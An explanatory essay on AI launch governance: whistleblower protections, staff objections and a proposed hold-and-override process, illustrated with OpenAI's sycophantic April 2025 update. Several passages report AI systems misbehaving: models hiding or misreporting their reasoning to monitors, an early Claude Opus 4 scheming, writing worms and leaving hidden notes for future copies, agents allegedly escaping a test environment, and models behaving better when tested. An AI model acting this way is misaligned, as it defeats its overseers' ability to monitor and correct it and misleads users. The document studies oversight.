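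### Agreements not to criticise the company

An employee who gets no answer internally may want to speak publicly, but a contract can financially penalize them for doing so. In June 2024, after a dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and its power to take back departing employees' shares, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked for whistleblower protection and "a culture of open criticism", as TechRepublic reported. The following month, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

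OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only when they bind both the company and the employee. Its confidentiality clauses may still restrict some public disclosures, but not reports to managers or regulators. When it published its new policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. A tester who published conversations with an unreleased model would therefore take a considerable risk.

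Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a memoir critical of the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left. Her case is not about an AI launch, but the Future of Life Institute thinks it undermines a reporting policy that looks reasonable as written.

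### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Certain employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and its response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom a report accuses.

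AIWI noticed that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may well provide both, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect them.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting to a manager, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This puts the employee in a much better position than most of the NRC's dissenters, who could seldom show why their ratings had fallen. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, but an employee can also sue for damages.

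From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the reports it has reviewed. This should give outsiders the first official evidence of whether anyone uses this route, though it will not cover complaints made only within a company.

### Would SB 53 protect a tester who thinks a chatbot feels off?

SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a tester who reports only a feeling that something is wrong, unless the tester could connect the feeling to a breach of law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful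 human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

Flattery fits none of these. It would also fail the single-incident test, because the harm is spread across separate conversations. The Institute for Law & AI warns that even a model that threatened hundreds of lives might not meet the definition if it did so through separate channels and at different times.

It is also unclear whether the Act would protect the tester. Protected employees must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model that leads to injury. The institute thinks this could include most people whose work involves safety, or only a small team, and that a court may have to decide. A model designer who judges tone might not qualify. The Act does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them as red-teamers.

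An employee with an unquantified concern can use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or breach exists. Someone who could not meet that higher standard might use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the Act if the company punished them.

Reporting a breach of law is a more promising route. California's general whistleblower law lets any employee do this, and SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, so a tester who knew the company had skipped a check required by the framework could report it. OpenAI made its promise to block launches on qualitative signals in a blog post, so breaking it would probably not violate SB 53. A tester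 might also argue that a flattering update breaks consumer protection law, especially now that state attorneys general have cited sycophancy in lawsuits against OpenAI. All of these routes require the tester to find a rule the company has broken, rather than persuade it that its judgement is wrong.

### Europe, New York and Washington

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of "infringements" of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Protection from retaliation for these reports began on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, although some member states may be slow to implement it. People who report are protected if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and may amount to a violation,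 even if they turn out to be wrong.

People who work with developers of general-purpose models can also report directly to the EU's AI Office through an online tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office has seven working days to confirm receipt, 14 to tell the person whether it can handle the case, and normally three months to report on any action. Those deadlines may be reasonable for investigating a breach, but HH was in use for less than a week, which is shorter than the time allowed to confirm receipt.

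Protection under European law also depends on reporting a breach, but the breach need not be of the AI Act. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* notes that the directive may have covered some AI-related reports about product safety, consumer protection and privacy before August. A tester in Dublin who thought a chatbot misled consumers might therefore have more protection than one who thought only that it was too eager to please.

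The original version of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, had a section giving similar protection to employees, including contractors and subcontractors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version removed this section. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

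Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require developers to set up internal channels, according to a discussion under *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for them to publish their policies. Congress had not passed it by late January 2026, when AIWI reviewed the law, and it is unclear whether it has made progress since. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, an existing federal law on financial markets, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

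Some lawyers advise insiders to be wary of internal channels. AIWI cites figures showing that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This is weaker evidence against internal reporting than it seems, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and most successful whistleblowers (75 per cent in 2021) also went to their employer first. Going straight to a regulator would also do little for a tester who wants to delay next week's update, since only the company is likely to act in time.

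### What happened when staff objected

In an early example of an objection to an AI launch, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the March 2023 release of the Bard chatbot because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, The New York Times reported that April. The newspaper's sources said the director who received their assessment removed the recommendation and played down the risks before it went to senior managers. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should proceed, and that she had corrected mistakes and added further risks. If the sources were right, a rule like NASA's, under which dissenters approve the written account of their objection, would have prevented the change.

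A more recent case is harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that in January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination. She told the newspaper that the allegation was false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The timing doesn't show that her opposition led to her firing. SB 53's burden-of-proof rule would hardly have helped settle the matter, because an erotica feature is not a catastrophic risk under the Act.

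An engineer of Palestinian heritage at Google DeepMind has told a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions. He objected to how customers would use the technology, which a launch review might not consider.

xAI staff went to the press about Project Skippy, in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok chatbot to recognise emotions. Business Insider received internal documents about the project in July 2025. Employees worried about misuse of their likenesses and about consent forms that gave xAI permanent rights to the recordings. The company had not responded publicly by late 2025.

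These are only the disputes that became public, so they cannot show how often AI companies listen to their staff. The institute knew of no public whistleblowing or retaliation case at Anthropic since mid-2025, which could mean that its staff are content or that their disputes have stayed internal.

### Doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Insiders also debated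 keeping future frontier models for internal use.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that the two companies would put profit first. Two dozen sources, not all of whom worked at the companies, cannot show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees. The dangers SB 53 names include a model escaping its developer's control, but not flattery. A covered employee with good grounds to fear such an escape could use the anonymous channel and expect monthly updates. SB 53's protection for reporting a danger does not cover telling a journalist.

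OpenAI replied by citing its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that the hardest safety work is still ahead. In the replies Mills reported, neither company said whether staff had raised their doubts through the internal channels or what answer they had received.

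## How could an AI launch review record and answer unquantified objections?

AI developers let staff report concerns, but none is known to guarantee that a tester's objection will be decided on its merits before a launch. A company could create a procedure for this by combining steps that other organisations already use. A tester would file a short written objection, which would pause the launch for a few days. Someone not responsible for the launch date would answer it. If the launch went ahead anyway, a named executive would sign for the decision, and staff would check whether the objector's prediction came true. Nobody has tested these steps together, and most of the evidence for them comes from organisations that move much more slowly than an AI company.

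### The objection record

NASA and the NRC both expect an objector to give reasons, likely consequences and a recommendation, but not a measurement. A record of objections to an AI launch would need a few additions, because engineers can retrain a model overnight and its faults are scattered across many conversations.

The objector would name the exact version they tested and describe what they saw. They would attach sample conversations and say how many they had searched to find them, since five bad answers are easy to find in a thousand. They would explain whom the behaviour might harm and how, and what finding would change their mind. They would also make a prediction that the company could check after launch.

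In an invented record for HH, OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, a tester might write that HH praises plans the current version questions, and that it did so in ten of about 40 attached conversations. The tester might add that the people most at risk are those deciding about their health or money with nobody else to consult. The tester would withdraw the objection if reviewers who did not know which version they were reading found no difference. The record might also include a prediction that, if HH is released, users will complain publicly about flattery within a week. Writing this record would take about an hour, and a manager could dispute every claim in it.

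The completed form that the NRC published in 2025 has two more features worth copying. Each of the four objectors marked in a table how much of the objection they agreed with, and all four agreed in full. They also updated their text in June, nearly three months after first writing it. An AI company could also ask co-signers to state whether they reached their view before talking to one another, because a second opinion is worth much more if it is independent.

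Some testers will not be able to fill in the record. An experienced colleague from outside the launch team could spend up to a day going through conversations with them. If a tester still could not name the behaviour, the concern would remain a flag and would not pause anything. However, two flags on the same version from testers who had not spoken to each other could reasonably count as an objection, because with the invented rates used earlier they raise the chance that the update is bad to 46 per cent. Concerns that people endorse in a pre-mortem could enter the process the same way.

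### Written objections as evidence

A company's lawyers may well advise against keeping such records, because agencies can demand documents to gather evidence before possible litigation. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an account from one person familiar with the investigation that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safeguarding practices and security incidents. Twelve days later the FTC demanded that Anthropic's executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

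In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general issued a subpoena more relevant to a tester's objection, demanding OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If an executive had signed a note in April 2025 saying that returning users mattered more than a tester's doubts about HH, OpenAI would probably have had to hand it over.

Staff write their worries down even without a formal process, so doing without formal records would not solve this problem. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) describes unsealed court evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that AI products could replace journalism. Private messages like these show that somebody foresaw a harm, and often nobody has written a considered reply.

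The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment. A dated record of who noticed what, and how managers answered, could help a company show that it neither ignored nor missed such signs. But if managers did ignore a warning, the record would prove that they knew about the risk, and a court may treat that more harshly than a failure to notice. NASA and the NRC face less of this legal risk from their forms because they do not sell products.

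Investigators may also ask about warnings directly. A follow-up letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about security incidents. One was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident could happen. A company with a register of objections could answer that quickly. Without one, it would have to search its staff's messages and might miss some warnings.

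Some precautions would reduce the exposure while keeping the record useful. Objectors could write down what they saw and what they expect, and leave out guesses about colleagues' motives. Lawyers could remove trade secrets from widely circulated copies but would not be allowed to soften the objector's wording. Copying a lawyer on every record would probably achieve little, because in the United States attorney-client privilege generally protects legal advice, not ordinary business decisions.

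The company bears the remaining risk, while many of the benefits go to users. Some companies will therefore not adopt the procedure unless a regulator requires it or protects the records.

### The hold and the answer

A complete record would pause the launch automatically. The periods in this table are guesses, which a company should replace once it has figures of its own:

| Part | Routine update | Major model | Closest precedent |
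|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Up to 3 working days | Up to 10 working days | The House of Lords' power to delay a bill |
| Who answers | A senior specialist outside the product team | An executive outside the product team, with a second reviewer | NASA's technical authorities and the NRC's non-concurrence rules |
| Launch despite the objection | A named executive signs first | The same, with a copy to the board's safety committee | Ministerial directions |
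| Appeal | One, decided in 1 working day | One, decided in 5 working days | An NRC employee's appeal to the executive director |
| Check on the prediction | Before each stage of the rollout | The same, and again after three months | The further trial that the FDA required for eteplirsen |
| Later review | A sample every quarter | Every objection | Internal audit |

The hold would end early if the answer satisfied the objector. Otherwise, an executive could release the update after the hold period and any appeal had ended, but only by signing for it. The update therefore could not launch by default, and the objector could not block it permanently.

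Major models get longer periods because they may have new capabilities that outsiders need time to test. A routine update changes less and is usually easier to withdraw, so the break-even price of a hold is lower, but it should not be exempt. One of the lessons OpenAI drew from HH was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". HH included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When engineers change what training rewards, as they did with HH, the company should have more people test the result by hand, whether or not it plans to announce the update.

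All objections to one version would share a single hold, so ten testers could not cause ten successive delays. Even if somebody had objected to all five of GPT-4o's first-year updates, three-day holds would have delayed them by 15 working days in total. A company that updates several models every month would face more frequent delays, and might have to let specialists merge repeated objections or answer minor ones on the first day.

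Objectors need another person to go to if the one who answers them has a stake in the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff who report a breach of the policy choose between recipients. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board.

A more serious problem is that a rival may launch during the hold. Anthropic argues in the same policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections might set the pace. That argument concerns long pauses over catastrophic risks, and it is much weaker when applied to delaying a change of tone by three days. An executive who still thought the delay too long would have a reason to answer the objection sooner.

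Anthropic also requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little risk beyond that from other companies' models. Other companies could adapt this rule by requiring the board's safety committee to sign any override based mainly on a rival's launch.

A written answer can easily look thorough without addressing every objection. The NRC executive who rejected the GE-Hitachi objection went through the objectors' five points in order. One point was that managers had not documented any assessment of how the new interpretation would affect other reactors. In the unredacted parts of his answer, he replied that the agency would consider future cases on their merits, but he did not provide an assessment or explain why none was needed. The objectors could have pointed this out if they had been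 allowed one reply.

An AI company could give objectors that reply and also require whoever answers to make a prediction. An executive who overrode the objection to HH would have had to write something like "users will not complain about flattery in larger numbers than after the last update". Pasting in a standard paragraph would be harder, because staff would later compare the prediction with what happened.

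### After an override

If an executive signed an override, the company would release the update in stages and look for the behaviour the objector described. Before each stage, someone would read a sample of conversations, as far as the company's privacy rules allowed, and send the results to the objector and the executive. If the predicted behaviour appeared, the rollout would stop at its current stage until the executive signed again. A week without a scandal would be little evidence by itself that the override was a good decision, since judging it that way would be outcome bias.

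The company would later review the objections and overrides, as well as some launches that nobody objected to. It would need those launches to learn how many faults its testers had missed. The review would cover whether each answer was timely and relevant, whose prediction came true, and how the objectors fared afterwards.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a team that could record and answer unquantified objections. Internal auditors assess whether a company's risk management and controls work, and report to the board. In the Three Lines Model, a standard scheme from the auditing profession, they are the third line, after the managers who run the business and the staff who oversee its risks. Schuett warns that an audit function adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it only helps if the auditors can recognise bad practices.

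A later article, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), leaves open how auditors should adapt their methods to evaluations of a model's behaviour. Auditors could fairly easily check whether an executive answered an objection on time, but they would need help from model designers to judge whether the answer was right.

The review would also deal with people who object for tactical reasons. It could check whether the behaviour in their records was real, and ask anyone who repeatedly described behaviour that colleagues could not find to get a co-signer. This would be fairer than taking away the right to trigger a hold from anyone whose predictions keep failing, which would catch too many honest people. In the earlier invented example, only about 17 per cent of flagged updates were bad, so an honest tester who objected five times would have about a 39 per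 cent chance (0.83⁵) of being wrong every time.

Managers under pressure may prefer changing the rules to following them. Under NASA's governance handbook, the level of the organisation that set a requirement must normally approve any exception to it, and the next level up must be told about the request. If an AI company adopted this rule and its board set the launch procedure, a product manager could not suspend the procedure for one urgent release.

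### Publishing a separate opinion

For a major model, a company could also publish an unresolved objection alongside its own assessment. AI developers have already done something similar with outside reviewers, mainly about the risk that a model might deceive or sabotage its developers.

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo gave the model instructions that invited scheming, often by telling it to pursue a goal "at any cost". The model deceived strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write computer worms and to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, although these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo did not think this version capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it "either internally or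 externally" because it schemed so often.

Anthropic printed that advice in the model's system card and answered it. It attributed the results largely to an uncorrected fault in the early version, which was far too willing to obey harmful instructions. It noted that the test scenarios were artificial, but called the increase since its previous model "highly concerning". Anthropic then released a corrected version without results from Apollo's tests on it. It relied on its own similar scenarios, which suggested that the model now behaved much like others on the market.

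*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it was strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again for the final tests, but adds that companies that admit no such risks are far worse. Anthropic may have been right about the final version, but its readers had to trust its judgement on the question Apollo had raised. If engineers change a model in response to an objection, the objector should get a chance to test the new version before the hold ends.

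That October, Anthropic published a fuller exchange. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by an internal team whose job is to challenge such arguments and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both reviewers agreed about the level of risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and they published without waiting for agreement.

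A launch review could work the same way, since the company can record an objection without first settling who is right. The pilot report was not much of a test of this idea, though, because its main subject, Opus 4, had been in use for months and nobody was asking Anthropic to withdraw it.

METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's tests were, because the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, as well as a draft of the internal team's review. It acknowledged that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer would not have before a launch.

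METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it, and would probably have disagreed from the report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A tester could usefully make the same distinction between a conclusion and the argument for it, accepting that HH was probably harmless while objecting that the A/B test had not shown it.

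Anthropic has since written parts of this practice into its policy. Its experts must seek feedback from colleagues on each risk report. That feedback goes to the chief executive with the report, and then to the board and the trust with the decision. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. But Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. The trust had not asked for one by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

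The reports come out every three to six months and would not normally include a worry about the tone of next week's update. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

If the objector and the company have not settled a dispute over a major model by launch day, the company could publish a page by the objector in the system card, next to its own answer. On the NRC's form, filers can ask managers to consider releasing it publicly, so the process starts with the filer's request. Some testers would prefer to stay anonymous, and a company might reasonably withhold details that would help attackers.

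### The April 2025 update, day by day

Suppose that a tester had filed the invented record about HH on the afternoon of Wednesday 23 April, the day before the rollout began. OpenAI has not published the dates of the testers' warnings, so this date is a guess. The known events come from OpenAI's accounts, and everything in the last column is supposition:

| Day | What happened | What the procedure would have required |
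|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 23 April | Nothing public | The tester files, and the hold begins |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout | Staff compare HH with the current version |
| Friday 25 April | Every user has HH | Reviewers judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them |
| Weekend | OpenAI watches the early signals and changes the system prompt late on Sunday | Nothing, as the hold counts only working days |
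| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback | The specialist answers, and the tester may appeal |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes | OpenAI drops HH, or an executive signs and releases it to 1 per cent of users |

On these assumptions, HH could not have reached ordinary users before the day on which OpenAI finished withdrawing it.

The comparison could have been done in two days. OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring (a model's tendency to copy its user's attitudes), although their work was not yet part of the launch process. They could have helped the tester write 100 bad plans and give each one to both versions. If HH had endorsed 40 of the plans and the current version 20, the gap would have been more than three standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. A gap of 25 to 20 could easily have been noise. An engineer could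 also have told them about the new reward signal, a plausible cause of the behavior that worried the tester. OpenAI's early assessment after the rollback was that adding this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the one that kept sycophancy in check.

The procedure could still have failed at several points. By OpenAI's account, nobody who tested HH by hand named sycophancy. If the tester's concern had stayed vague and no second tester had independently flagged HH, the rollout would have begun on Thursday, as it did.

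The comparison could also have been misleading. The current version was reportedly sycophantic too, so HH might have looked only slightly worse. Unless reviewers were told to judge by the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, they might have preferred the flattering answers, as users in the A/B test apparently did. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the behaviour worse in some cases, so tests on new accounts, which have no such memory, might have understated the problem.

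Finally, the executive might have read a clear result and launched anyway because users were returning more often. In the real rollout, complaints began almost immediately, so the tester's prediction might well have come true within days, before the other 99 per cent of users had the update. But if the first users had enjoyed the praise and not complained, the rollout would have continued, with the tester's objection and the executive's signature on file.
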